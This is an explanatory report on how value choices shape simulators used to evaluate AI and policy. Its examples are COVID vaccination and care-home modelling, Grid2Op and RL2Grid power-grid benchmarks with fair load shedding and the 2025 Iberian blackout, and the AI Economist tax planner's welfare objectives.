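The modelling paper concludes that the benefits "far outweigh the risk", both for society and for individuals over 40, but acknowledges that true risks vary within age groups. Harvard and colleagues object that a conclusion true on average for people over 40 can be wrong for some of them. They do not show that extra groups would have changed the advice for front-line workers in general.

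### One epidemic and three values

When a simulator distinguishes groups, somebody has to decide what to do with each group's results. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* (Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much that decision changes the best vaccination strategy.

A compartment model of Melbourne divides the population into 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 people aged 70 or over. In the model, the vaccine fully protects 53% of recipients against infection and makes the disease milder for the others. An unvaccinated person aged 70 or over who catches the virus spends 0.079 days in hospital on average, about 31 times as long as a younger person. But younger people are three times as likely to need hospital care for a side effect of the vaccine.

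The researchers scored each strategy on three measures:

1. *Total burden*, the number of days that everyone spends in hospital because of the disease or the vaccine.
2. *Inequality of infection burden*, the amount by which the two groups' hospital days from infection differ from equal shares per person.
3. *Inequality of side effects*, the same measure for hospital days caused by the vaccine.

They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and combined them into a loss, which the best strategy minimises:

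L = (1 − w₁ − w₂) · total burden + w₁ · infection inequality + w₂ · side-effect inequality.

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much someone cares about each kind of equality. The researchers simulated vaccinating every proportion of each group, in steps of 2%, for three values of R₀. An R₀ of 3.4 represents the Omicron variant in Melbourne, where many people already had some immunity. The table shows the best strategy when nearly all the weight is on one measure.

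| R₀ | Lowest total burden | Equal infection burden | Equal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Everyone aged 70 or over, and enough younger people to prevent a large epidemic | Everyone aged 70 or over, and more younger people than that | Fewer younger people |
| 3.4 | Everyone | Everyone | About 30% of younger people |
| 9 | Everyone | Everyone aged 70 or over, and no younger people | About 30% of younger people |

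The figure is 30% because younger people are three times as likely to suffer a serious side effect. The burden per person is therefore equal when the proportion of younger people vaccinated is about a third of the proportion of older people. This strategy leaves most younger people unprotected and leads to more infections in both groups.

When R₀ is 9, the vaccine can no longer prevent a large epidemic, so the way to make the two groups' infection burdens more equal is to let more younger people fall ill. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Zarebski and colleagues write that people who advocate equity in public health do not want this, and that the paper's extreme weightings only illustrate possible conflicts.

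For most weightings, reducing total burden did not conflict with equalizing infection burden. With no weight on side effects, the best strategy stayed the same until w₁ exceeded 0.95. But as w₂, the weight on equality of side effects, rose past 0.1, the best strategy began to leave younger people unvaccinated. At R₀ values of 3.4 and 9 this change was abrupt, so two people with only slightly different values could recommend very different strategies.

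Rescaling gives the weight of 0.1 more influence than its size suggests. Given the model's parameters, the inequality of side effects never exceeds about 360 hospital days, whereas total burden varies by tens of thousands. Because both are rescaled to the same range, a weight of 0.1 makes one day of inequality count roughly ten times as much as one day of total burden. Anyone choosing such weights should therefore also check them in the original units.

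Choosing hospital days as the outcome is also a value judgment. A care-home resident who dies without going to hospital adds nothing to any of the three measures. Zarebski and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out income, ethnicity and the burden of staying at home.

### Care homes in the COVID-19 models

UK care-home residents are probably the best-documented example of a group that epidemic models neglected and that then suffered severely from the disease. According to the transcript of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing of *30th June 2025* (2025), more than 43,000 people died with COVID-19 in care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. Hall and colleagues found that England alone had 29,542 more care-home deaths than expected by 7 August 2020, equivalent to 6.5% of all care-home beds.

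Caring Times reported in *Government failed to follow WHO advice on minimising care home Covid outbreaks* that the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that models used to prepare for a pandemic had left out care homes because they focused on influenza. Hall knows of no modelling specifically of care homes between 2012 and 2020. A recent review by his research group found very few models of care-home outbreaks, and those lacked real data. Yet Hall had co-written papers in 2012 and 2014 on how influenza spreads in enclosed communities, and the first warned that a slow response could leave most residents infected.

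It is harder to show that the missing models led to bad decisions. The most criticised decision was to move patients out of hospitals quickly to free beds. According to the mathematician Kit Yates (2026), who summarises the inquiry's report from October that year, about 25,000 people went from English hospitals into care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020, many of them untested. England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not at first advise isolating everyone discharged into a care home, which the inquiry called a "significant omission".

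Hall's group was not asked to model this policy before the government published it, but ministers could have seen the danger without a model. According to Yates, governments already knew that residents were exceptionally vulnerable, and by mid-March there was enough evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus to justify isolating every new arrival.

A model might also have drawn attention to other routes of infection, such as staff, who carried the virus in and out of care homes every day. Public Health England linked only 97 outbreaks, or 1.6%, to infections that residents had probably caught in hospital. A genetic study in the east of England found that 5.8% of care-home cases definitely came from hospitals. Both figures may be too low because testing was limited, but Hall's working group concluded that hospital discharges were very unlikely to have been the main cause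 of the first wave of outbreaks.

The government's models did include care homes to some extent. In early 2020 Hall's research group studied *cocooning*, or shielding vulnerable people from contact with others. In a version from May, cutting the chance that the virus entered a typical care home from 99% to 10% reduced deaths by about 22,000, or 83%. The model did not specify how to achieve this, and Hall points out that staff have families and lives outside work. He also thinks more detailed knowledge of staffing might not have changed the advice during the first wave.

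Some evidence points the other way. Disability Rights UK, a charity, complained that guidance for care homes relied "too much on modelling for influenza", according to NHS Providers' *covid 19 public inquiry module 2 week 2*. This is a campaigning group's judgment and does not establish which model influenced which part of the guidance. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said that adult social care appeared to be "something of an afterthought", according to Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)*. If so, the same neglect may explain both the missing models and the late protection, without one having caused the other.

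The ban on visitors is better evidence that an omission affected advice. Hall says that the early models "failed to account for the psychological impact" of keeping residents from their families. In summer 2020 Hall asked a health economist to compare the harms. The economist found that the risk from loneliness was probably about ten times the risk from the disease, partly because staff could bring in the virus whether or not visitors came. The working group then felt able to advise letting visitors return with precautions.

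Here the modellers included the right people but left out loneliness, one of the main ways in which a policy could hurt them. Hall says they did so because putting a value on wellbeing is political, whereas they "were meant to be looking at hard scientific concepts". Leaving loneliness out was still a value judgment, because it gave the harm a weight of zero. Marsden (2026) reports in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* that the inquiry later found visiting restrictions had done "immense" harm. The factor of ten is very rough, because Hall's account is one participant's recollection and the data on loneliness were limited.

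Other harms were missing from more models. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* notes that few COVID-19 models tried to estimate how restrictions affected deaths from all causes. It also mentions that India's lockdown displaced migrant workers from the cities, but does not attribute this to a model.

### The modellers' defence

Modellers have good reasons for using few groups, and the most basic is missing data. Hall lists four things a model needs: how the disease behaves, who meets whom, how many cases occur, and how the disease and the restrictions affect people's quality of life. At the start of the pandemic, modellers had none of these for COVID-19. For adults with learning disabilities, they lacked even a count of how many people the restrictions affected. Researchers who tried to record contacts in care homes with Bluetooth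 devices had difficulty installing them during a lockdown, and care homes may differ greatly from one another.

Dividing the population into more groups also adds parameters. A model with G groups needs G(G + 1)/2 contact rates if meetings between two groups count the same in both directions. Two groups need three rates. Five age bands, two sexes, five racial groups and five income levels make 250 groups, which need 31,375 rates. Nobody has measured most of these, so modellers would have to guess them or derive them from further assumptions.

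Small groups also produce unreliable estimates. If ten people in a group die, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18. A policy could seem to double the group's risk by chance.

Biased data can even make a high-risk group look low-risk. People with poor access to healthcare get fewer tests, so a model fitted to recorded cases may underestimate their risk. Publishing separate risks can also stigmatise a group. Harvard and colleagues mention health economists who deliberately left age and sex out of their models to prevent discrimination. Their motive was reasonable, but without those variables nobody can use the models to check whether a policy discriminates by age or sex.

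The last constraint is computing time. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) notes that agent-based models are hard to scale up to whole countries. PandemicSimulator takes about 20 times as long per step for 10,000 people as for 1,000. But a town of 1,000 is too small to represent some groups. If the same share of people lived in care homes as in England, the town would have about eight care home residents, too few to fill one typical home.

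These arguments are strong against a model with 250 groups, but much weaker against adding one or two. An evaluator could add a single care home to a larger simulated town and try a wide range of contact rates between staff and residents, as with the missing data on wheelchair users' walking pace. The evaluator would look for plausible rates at which the AI's policy makes the residents worse off.

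Evaluators also have more time than the modellers of March 2020, who had to advise governments within days. An AI system meant to help manage the next epidemic can be tested before that epidemic starts. If a group is still too hard to model, evaluators can follow the advice of *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* and state clearly which values the model leaves out.

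## Choosing which failures count and what they cost: power grid simulators

Even when a simulator contains the right people, the evaluator has to decide which events count as failures and how serious each one is. Almost everyone agrees that a blackout is bad, but a power cut can affect one village for an hour or a whole country for a day, and an evaluation needs a rule for comparing the two. The rules in Grid2Op's contests and benchmarks show how much this choice matters.

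### How Grid2Op works

In Grid2Op, power lines connect substations, and many substations supply *loads*, which are towns, factories or other customers that draw power. At each five-minute step, Grid2Op reads prepared data on how much power the customers want and how much the generators plan to produce. The AI observes the state of the network and may act. A program called a solver then calculates how much power flows through each line.

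If a line is overloaded, the AI can reroute power at almost no cost by changing the connections inside a substation. Changing the generators' output is expensive because their owners need compensation. But rerouting is hard to plan, because a single large substation can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements.

A line that carries too much power for too long can suffer permanent damage. In the RL2Grid benchmark, the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes such cascades as the cause of real blackouts.

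Their paper reports on the 2020 edition of a series of contests that RTE and its partners began in 2019. More than 300 people took part. Each AI had to run a network through 24 week-long test scenarios. In one of the two tracks, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. An AI scored 0 if it did no better than a controller that never acts, and 80 if it completed the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but nobody earned any of them. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51.

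Marchesini and colleagues tested several standard learning algorithms in RL2Grid's month-long runs and measured the *survival rate*, the share of the month for which the grid kept running. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best algorithm averaged 99%. On the tested grids with 36 or 118 substations, no algorithm averaged more than 29%. The best results came from algorithms that also followed simple rules based on what human operators do, such as leaving the grid alone when no line is close to its limit. Each algorithm had at most 48 hours of computing time, so these figures are a baseline and do not show the limit of what AI can do.

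### When any lost supply ends the run

In the 2020 contest, a run ended as soon as any substation lost some of its supply. If one AI cut off a single village at noon and another blacked out the entire network at the same moment, both runs would last equally long. The simulator did not calculate how long the village would have waited for power or whether the outage would have spread.

This rule also excludes *load shedding*, where real operators can deliberately cut off some customers in an emergency to prevent a wider collapse. An AI that did this in the contest would have lost immediately, so the contest could not show which customers an AI would cut off if it had to choose, or whether it would choose the same ones every time.

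The organisers wanted controllers that keep everyone supplied, and the rule suits that purpose. It is also simple and easy to check. It becomes a problem if somebody uses the scores to judge how much harm a controller might do when things go wrong.

RL2Grid, the more recent benchmark, still ends the run when the grid cannot meet the total demand. One of its safety constraints also uses a yes-or-no variable,

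Lₜ = 1 if generation is less than demand at time t, and 0 otherwise.

A shortage of 1 megawatt (MW) and a shortage of 1,000 MW both give Lₜ = 1. The simulator already has the data needed to distinguish them, because it includes the demand at each substation.

In *Allow loads / generators to be disconnected without a game over*, DEUCE1957 (2024) asked Grid2Op's developers to let a run continue after a partial outage. The software's own page, Donnot's *Grid2op* (2020), has since added a tutorial on the "detachment" of loads and generators, so evaluators may no longer have to accept the old rule that such an outage ends the run. Those who relax the rule should record how much electricity each substation went without, and for how long, because otherwise the simulation won't show who suffered from the outage.

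### What a lost megawatt-hour costs

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the score that the organisers of the 2022 contest based on three costs: the energy lost as heat in the lines, the AI's own actions, and blackouts. If the AI failed before the end of a scenario, the blackout cost was the amount of electricity left to supply, multiplied by the current market price.

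Economists calculate the cost of a blackout using the *value of lost load*, an estimate of the harm to customers from each megawatt-hour (MWh) that they need but don't receive. This is usually far higher than the market price of electricity. If customers go without 100 MWh, the blackout costs €1 million at an assumed value of lost load of €10,000 per MWh, compared with €6,000 at a market price of €60 per MWh.

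Using the current price also makes an outage on a windy winter night, when electricity may be cheap, count for less than one on a calm evening, even if people need their heating just as much.

The value of lost load also varies between customers. Economists can estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing a firm's output by the electricity it uses. A metal smelter may lose less per MWh than an office because it uses much more electricity, even though its total loss is large. What households would pay depends partly on their income, so a rich family's freezer could count for more than a poor family's heating. A household average also doesn't reflect the loss to someone who relies on a ventilator at home. An evaluator can use separate values or one value for everybody, but either choice is a judgment about whose losses matter and how much.

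Studies price lost electricity very differently. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) assumes $2,000 per MWh, while *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) uses $500,000. The larger figure is a penalty that makes a program treat power cuts as a last resort, so it should not be read as an estimate of what customers lose. Any comparison of outage "costs" between the two studies would reflect this 250-fold difference in price.

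### When the price changes the result

Serré and colleagues point out that the blackout cost is much higher than the other two. An AI that completes a scenario therefore always gets a better score than one that fails it. This holds whether an unsupplied MWh costs €60 or €10,000.

The price can matter when one AI is more reliable and another is cheaper to run. Let C be an AI's operating cost over all the scenarios, U the electricity it fails to supply, and V the price of each unsupplied MWh. Its total cost is C + VU. Two AIs, A and B, have the same total cost when

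V = (C_B − C_A) / (U_A − U_B).

For example, suppose A fails one of 24 scenarios and leaves 100 MWh unsupplied. B completes all 24 but spends €500 more than A on each of the other 23, or €11,500 in total. Their total costs are equal if unsupplied energy is priced at €115 per MWh. At the market price of €60, A is cheaper overall. At €10,000, B is cheaper by almost €1 million. The contest also converted costs into scores between −100 and 100, which could change the comparison, so this example doesn't show that any real ranking was wrong.

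The price matters even more when an AI has to decide whether to pay for safety. Suppose it can spend €50,000 on changing the generators' output to remove a 10% risk of losing 100 MWh. The expected loss is 10 MWh, which is worth €600 at the market price and €100,000 at the assumed value of lost load. An AI trained to minimise costs would accept the risk at the first price and pay to remove it at the second.

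### Why the same places can lose power repeatedly

A designer who allows load shedding might tell the AI to cut off as little power as possible in total. This can disadvantage the same places in every shortage, even though it sounds neutral.

Power lines lose energy as heat, and they usually lose more on the way to distant places. In a hypothetical network, delivering 1 MW to a nearby town requires 1.02 MW of generation, while delivering 1 MW to a remote town requires 1.08 MW. If a generator fails and leaves the network 10 MW short, the operator could cut 9.80 MW from the nearby town (10 / 1.02) or 9.26 MW from the remote one (10 / 1.08). An AI that minimises the total cut will choose the remote town, because that cut is about half a megawatt smaller. If the remote town normally uses 10 MW, it loses 93% of its supply.

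The AI will make the same choice at the next shortage because the lines will be the same length. After 20 such shortages, the remote town will have lost most of its power 20 times, while the nearby town will never have lost any. Fang and colleagues note that methods designed to minimise line losses tend to cut off remote places.

Bottlenecks can have a similar effect, because if the lines into a region cannot carry enough power, cuts elsewhere may do little to help. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* that the most cost-effective cuts may be biased towards certain locations, especially in emergencies or when operators need to relieve local congestion. One of their remedies is to cap how far the percentage cut in any place may exceed the average.

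The layout of the network also limits how equal the cuts can be. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) gives an example with three households that each need 2 kilowatts and a power station that can supply only 4. Households 1 and 3 are connected directly to the station, but household 2 can receive power only through household 1. The allocation that does most for the worst-off household supplies households 2 and 3 for half the time each, and household 1, which has a better position on the network, all the time. An evaluator should therefore compare an AI's decisions with the fairest result that the network allows, because perfect equality may be impossible.

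### A Gini coefficient for power cuts

Fang and colleagues propose a measure of how unequally an operator distributes power cuts, and a way to limit the inequality. They adapt the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For each place i, let rᵢ be the fraction of its demand that the operator cuts. With n places and an average fraction r̄, the grid Gini coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)r̄).

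The numerator adds up the differences between every pair of places, so G = 0 if every place loses the same fraction. If one place bears the entire cut, G = 1.

They tested the measure on a standard network with 14 *buses*, or connection points, 11 of which have customers. They doubled the demand to put the grid under stress, then removed its largest generator. The remaining generators could produce 440 MW, but customers wanted 518 MW, so at least 78 MW of demand had to go unmet.

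An optimisation program then chose the cuts that minimised the cost of generation plus a penalty of $500,000 for each MWh cut. With no effective limit on inequality, all the cuts fell on three buses, and eight others lost nothing. Bus 3 had the largest cut in megawatts but kept a good part of its supply because its demand was by far the highest. Bus 14 lost almost all of its supply.

When Fang and colleagues required G to be no more than 0.05, the program spread the cuts across the network. The total cut grew by 1.03 MW, from about 81 to 82 MW, and the total cost rose by 1.27%. The rise in cost mostly reflects the larger cut, because the penalty makes up nearly all of the cost. In this example, spreading the cuts kept one place from losing nearly all its power and left a little over 1% more demand unmet.

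This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small network and one failure. The coefficient also gives every bus equal weight, so a bus with 7 MW of demand counts as much as one with 188 MW. It treats equal percentage cuts as equally harmful, although losing a fifth of its power may be more dangerous for a hospital than for a shopping centre.

The coefficient also depends on the period over which losses are counted. Operators sometimes spread a long shortage by cutting off one district after another. If only one district is without power at a time, G = 1 for each cut, which looks as unfair as possible. But if ten districts each lose power once for the same length of time, their total losses for the year are equal. If one district lost power all ten times, G would also be 1 for each cut. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to add up each district's losses over many events before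 calculating the coefficient.

### Which line to repair first

After a storm, operators face a similar choice with repair crews. Mao and colleagues simulated a local network with 33 buses that six broken lines had split into seven areas. Ten crew members had 24 hours to repair the lines. Some areas had solar panels, batteries or a generator, while others had no power until a crew reconnected them.

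The researchers first looked for the plan with the lowest total cost, counting $73 for each MWh supplied and $2,000 for each MWh that customers went without. In this plan, crews first repaired lines that benefited areas with higher demand. Area 6, which had lower demand and no generators of its own, had no power for 17 hours.

Another plan gave the worst-served bus the largest possible share of the electricity it needed. Under this plan, crews repaired the line to Area 6 earlier, and the blackout there lasted 10 hours. The table compares these plans with one that favoured fairness but could cost at most 25% more than the cheapest.

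| Plan | Share of demand met at the worst-served bus | Total cost | Reduction in electricity supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 29% | $14,710 | None |
| Fairness with a cost limit | 42% | $15,980 | 1.0% |
| Best result for the worst-served bus | 58% | $22,410 | 5.8% |

The last plan costs 52.4% more than the first, mainly because it leaves more of the demand elsewhere unmet. The study's figures imply that the total shortfall grows from about 4.8 to 8.8 MWh. Someone who wants to minimise the total shortfall would reject this plan, but someone who thinks nobody should be without power for 17 hours might accept it. The middle plan may appeal to both, since it costs only 8.6% more than the cheapest and gives the worst-served bus nearly half of the possible improvement.

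Raising the cost limit from 25% to 40% or 50% did not lead to a fairer plan. A crew either repairs a line early or doesn't, so the results improve in jumps. The plan that shortens the blackout to 10 hours adds slightly more than 50% to the cost, so an operator with a 50% limit would miss it.

The apparent price of fairness also depends on the value of lost load. At $10,000 per MWh, the last plan would cost about 74% more than the first, even though changing this value would not change what happens to crews or customers under either plan. Reporting the hours without power and the unsupplied MWh alongside the cost would let readers apply their own values.

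Mao and colleagues also tested plans that prioritized more vulnerable communities. In the evening, when solar power ran short, these plans kept a bus with the highest vulnerability score fully supplied and made larger cuts at buses with the lowest. Some of this improvement came from dividing the available power differently, without changing the repair schedule. But the researchers assigned the vulnerability scores at random, so the results show how the method works but don't describe any real community. The simulation also assumed that the operator knew about all the damage from the start.

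### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

All these methods assume that the simulator can produce the kind of outage that matters. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in what European grid operators call the most severe blackout on their system in over 20 years. Their association, ENTSO-E (2026), published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including power oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected when the voltage rose too high.

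Voltage on a grid depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth along the lines without delivering energy to customers. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce more of it than they absorb, which raises the voltage. Generators and special equipment can absorb the excess. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains why they did not absorb enough of it in Spain. Renewable generators did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required. Operators had to switch on some of the equipment by hand and ran out of time.

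Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had acted to dampen oscillations on the grid. Their measures worked but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. About 20 seconds later, another 1,655 MW disconnected within two seconds. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

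Automatic load shedding started, but ENTSO-E says it could not stop the blackout because the problem was excessive voltage. Cutting off customers helps when a grid has too little power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

A simulator built around line overloads could hardly have shown this. RL2Grid's safety constraints cover unmet demand, overloaded lines, and the grid splitting into separate parts, but not high voltage. The state it gives the AI includes how heavily each line is loaded, but not voltage levels. The simulator also advances five minutes at a time, while the decisive events took 24 seconds.

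The reward could even encourage the wrong action in such a situation. RL2Grid rewards an AI for keeping lines well below their capacity. This is usually good practice, but in Spain lower loading contributed to the rise in voltage, so the AI's reward could have increased as the danger grew. This does not show that an AI trained on RL2Grid would have caused the blackout.

The builders cannot fairly be blamed for failing to predict this. ENTSO-E describes the event as the first blackout of its kind in Europe, and Marot and colleagues had designed their contest around the cause of blackouts they knew. Standard safety checks did not detect the danger either. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators had calculated that morning that the grid was *N-1 secure*, meaning it could withstand the failure of any single component.

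Evaluators can now add high voltage to their harm lists and change the simulator accordingly. Grid2Op's documentation says users can in theory connect any solver, including one that simulates rapid changes, and can replace the way the program controls voltage. Evaluators would also need to model the devices that disconnect generators when voltage is too high. ENTSO-E found that many of these devices in Spain had settings that departed from the official requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A simulator that assumed every generator followed the rules could therefore have shown a safe grid on the day of the blackout, so evaluators would have to find out how the real devices are set.

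## Choosing how to add up gains and losses: economic simulators

A tax change usually makes some people richer and others poorer, so even if a simulator records each person's income exactly, the evaluator still has to decide whether the change is an improvement. Economists make this decision with a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns the outcomes for everyone into one number. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same two tax policies in opposite orders.

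### A small economy with an AI tax planner

Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained an AI planner to set taxes in a simulated economy with four workers (*The AI Economist*, 2020). Their 2021 paper, also called *The AI Economist*, added simulated economies with ten workers.

The workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the worker between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. A run lasts ten tax years. Before each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

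The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. Workers who earn least from building learn on their own to gather materials and sell them to the best builders. High earners also learn to shift income between years so that more of it is taxed at low rates.

Each worker tries to maximise *utility*, a number that stands for how well off the worker is:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L.

C is the number of coins the worker has after tax, and L is the worker's total effort so far. Building a house adds 2.1 to L, and moving one step adds 0.21. The parameter η (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose their value as a worker gets richer. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.23, which makes an extra coin worth about 1.7 times as much to a worker with 100 coins as to one with 1,000. If η were 1, the extra coin would be worth ten times as much to the poorer worker as to the richer one.

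This number is used to predict how hard workers will try to earn more, and researchers could compare that prediction with real behaviour. When the planner adds up utilities, the number also affects how much the total rises if a coin moves from a rich worker to a poor one, which is partly a value judgment.

### Two objectives for the planner

The first objective is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities,

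W₁ = Σᵢ ωᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the utility of worker i. The weight ωᵢ is proportional to 1/Cᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, so poorer workers count for more. The 2021 paper calls this objective "utilitarian", a word that usually means giving everyone equal weight.

The second objective multiplies equality by productivity:

W₂ = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins, Σᵢ Cᵢ. Equality is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient from the measure of unequal power cuts, applied to coins instead:

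G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Cᵢ).

N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if all workers have the same number of coins and 0 if one worker has them all.

Suppose four workers in one economy have 10 coins each. The total is 40 and equality is 1, so the product is 40. In a second economy, they have 5, 10, 15 and 50 coins, a total of 80. The differences between the six pairs add up to 140, and the formula counts each pair twice, so G = 280 / (2 × 3 × 80) ≈ 0.58. Equality is then about 0.42 and the product about 33, so the second economy scores lower even though it has twice as many coins.

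The table includes three other formulas. The utility figures use η = 0.23 and leave out effort, which would lower both economies' scores by the same amount if everyone worked equally hard.

| Formula | Coins: 10, 10, 10, 10 | Coins: 5, 10, 15, 50 | Better economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total coins | 40 | 80 | Unequal |
| Average utility | 6.35 | 10.95 | Unequal |
| Equality × productivity | 40 | 33.3 | Equal |
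| Utility weighted by inverse income | 6.35 | 6.17 | Equal |
| Coins of the poorest worker | 10 | 5 | Equal |

One argument for preferring the economy with more total coins is that it could share its 80 coins equally, giving each of the four workers 20, which is better for all of them than 10. This is a good argument if the sharing happens, but without it the poorest worker still has 5. There may also be fewer than 80 coins to share, because higher taxes discourage work in this simulator, as they do in real economies.

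### Weights hidden in a formula

Multiplying equality by productivity looks like an even-handed compromise, but a little algebra shows how it treats each worker. With four workers, ordered from the poorest (C₁) to the richest (C₄), the product equals

W₂ = 2C₁ + (4/3)C₂ + (2/3)C₃ + 0 · C₄.

An extra coin for the poorest worker counts three times as much as one for the second richest, and an extra coin for the richest counts for nothing. If the richest worker lost 35 of their 50 coins in a fire, the product would still be 33.3. The richest worker's earnings still matter to the planner, because taxes on them pay for transfers to the others.

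The product also ignores effort. If a tax made everyone work twice as hard for one more coin each, the product would rise.

The weighted sum does include effort, but it can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. Suppose the richest worker's 50 coins become 500 and nothing else changes. The score falls from 6.17 to 5.94 because that worker's weight shrinks so much. Few people who want to help the poor would endorse that result. An evaluator can find such surprises by trying a formula on a few invented economies before using it to train or test anything.

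### What the planner achieved

The main alternative was the Saez tax, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from the *elasticity*, or how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The formula is optimal in a simple economy where each person makes one decision and nobody trades, and the AI planner learned nearly the same rates there.

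In the full simulator, the planner did better. In one world with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by just over 8% on weighted utility and just over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers on the same kind of map, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The comparison favored the Saez tax, since Zheng and colleagues tried many values of the elasticity and used the one that worked best for each objective. The percentages are not comparable with each other, because adding a constant to everyone's utility would change the 8% without changing anything about the workers' lives.

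The choice of objective mattered most when the researchers compared the two older tax systems. The Saez tax always scored higher on weighted utility than a simplified version of the US federal income tax, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. An evaluator choosing between these two taxes could have recommended either one, depending on the objective.

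Something similar may have happened when the 2020 team tested taxes on people playing a simplified version of the game for money. The AI's tax did about as well as the Saez tax when scored by equality times productivity, but significantly better than every alternative when scored by weighted utility. The two results come from different batches of games, so the formula may not be the only reason for the difference.

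In the 2020 paper, the researchers hope the system will "enable an objective study of the impact of economic policies". A simulator can show how a tax affects each simulated worker, but people who accept that result can still disagree about which tax is better because they have different values. Running more simulations will not resolve that disagreement. The 8% and 12% figures therefore show that the planner is good at pursuing a goal somebody gives it, which is what the researchers set out to test.

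### People and harms outside the simulator

Every worker in the simulator can work, and workers earn coins only by building and trading. A parent who looks after children all day would appear, if at all, as a worker who stands still. So the simulator cannot show that a tax makes it harder for parents to combine care with a paid job.

Leaving out such people also changes the equality score. Suppose the economy of four workers with 10 coins each also includes a fifth adult, who earns nothing because she cares for her father. Counting her lowers equality from 1 to 0.75 and the product from 40 to 30.

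The simulator also leaves out disabled people, though less obviously, because all workers spend the same effort on a given action, such as building. A tax that pushed people into longer hours might be tolerable for most workers but ruinous for someone with a chronic illness, and the simulator cannot represent that difference.

Workers also cannot go into debt, because they cannot offer more coins than they have and the program taxes only income they have already received. In real life, a tax bill can arrive after a person has spent the money on rent.

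The simulator returns all tax revenue to the workers as equal cash payments, so it has no hospitals or schools that a tax cut could damage. Workers' skills also stay fixed throughout a run. An evaluator therefore could not use it to find out whether lower taxes today would leave the next generation less educated.

Finally, the simulated workers are very good at the game, having practised under taxes for a billion steps. Each one also receives the equal payment automatically. Real people miss deadlines and fail to claim money they are entitled to, so a complicated tax can hurt them even if its rates are ideal. When people played the game, they sometimes blocked each other's way to the wood and stone or trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

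Zheng and colleagues do not present their work as a test of a real tax system, where these gaps would be serious. They state in an ethical disclaimer that the simulator does not cover the full range of opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face, and that nobody should apply the conclusions to a real economy. They add that deciding how realistic a simulator must be "will require widespread consultation".

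The researchers also warn that somebody could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and avoid responsibility by pointing to the AI's recommendation. Data that under-represent some communities could bias the taxes, and richer data could allow a government to set a different tax for each person. Two outside reviewers, a law professor and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, raised no further concerns. The researchers also encouraged users to publish a model card describing the ethical issues.

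This is more than most of the simulator papers discussed so far offer. The paper says less about the choice of objective, although the researchers want future simulators to "incorporate different societal values". They rightly regard the freedom to choose any objective as a strength of the method, but it also means that whoever runs the system has to choose one and defend the choice.

### Negishi weights in climate economics

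Climate economists have argued for years over a similar choice. They use *integrated assessment models*, which link the economy to the climate, to calculate how much the world should spend on cutting emissions. Many of these models divide the world into regions and maximise a weighted sum of the regions' welfare.

The models assume, like the AI Economist, that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. With equal weights, a model would therefore recommend moving enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones. To prevent this, many modellers use *Negishi weights*, which they named after the economist Takashi Negishi. The weight of region i is

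αᵢ = 1 / u′(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is consumption per person and u′(xᵢ) is the extra utility from one more dollar. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, then u′(x) = 1/x and the weight equals x. The welfare of someone who consumes $50,000 a year then counts 25 times as much as that of someone who consumes $2,000. The two effects cancel, so a dollar counts the same wherever it goes.

The AI Economist's first objective does the opposite. If the weights stay fixed, an extra coin for a worker with 100 coins counts about 17 times as much as one for a worker with 1,000. Both formulas are weighted sums of utility, so readers learn little from the label "welfare-maximising" unless they know the weights.

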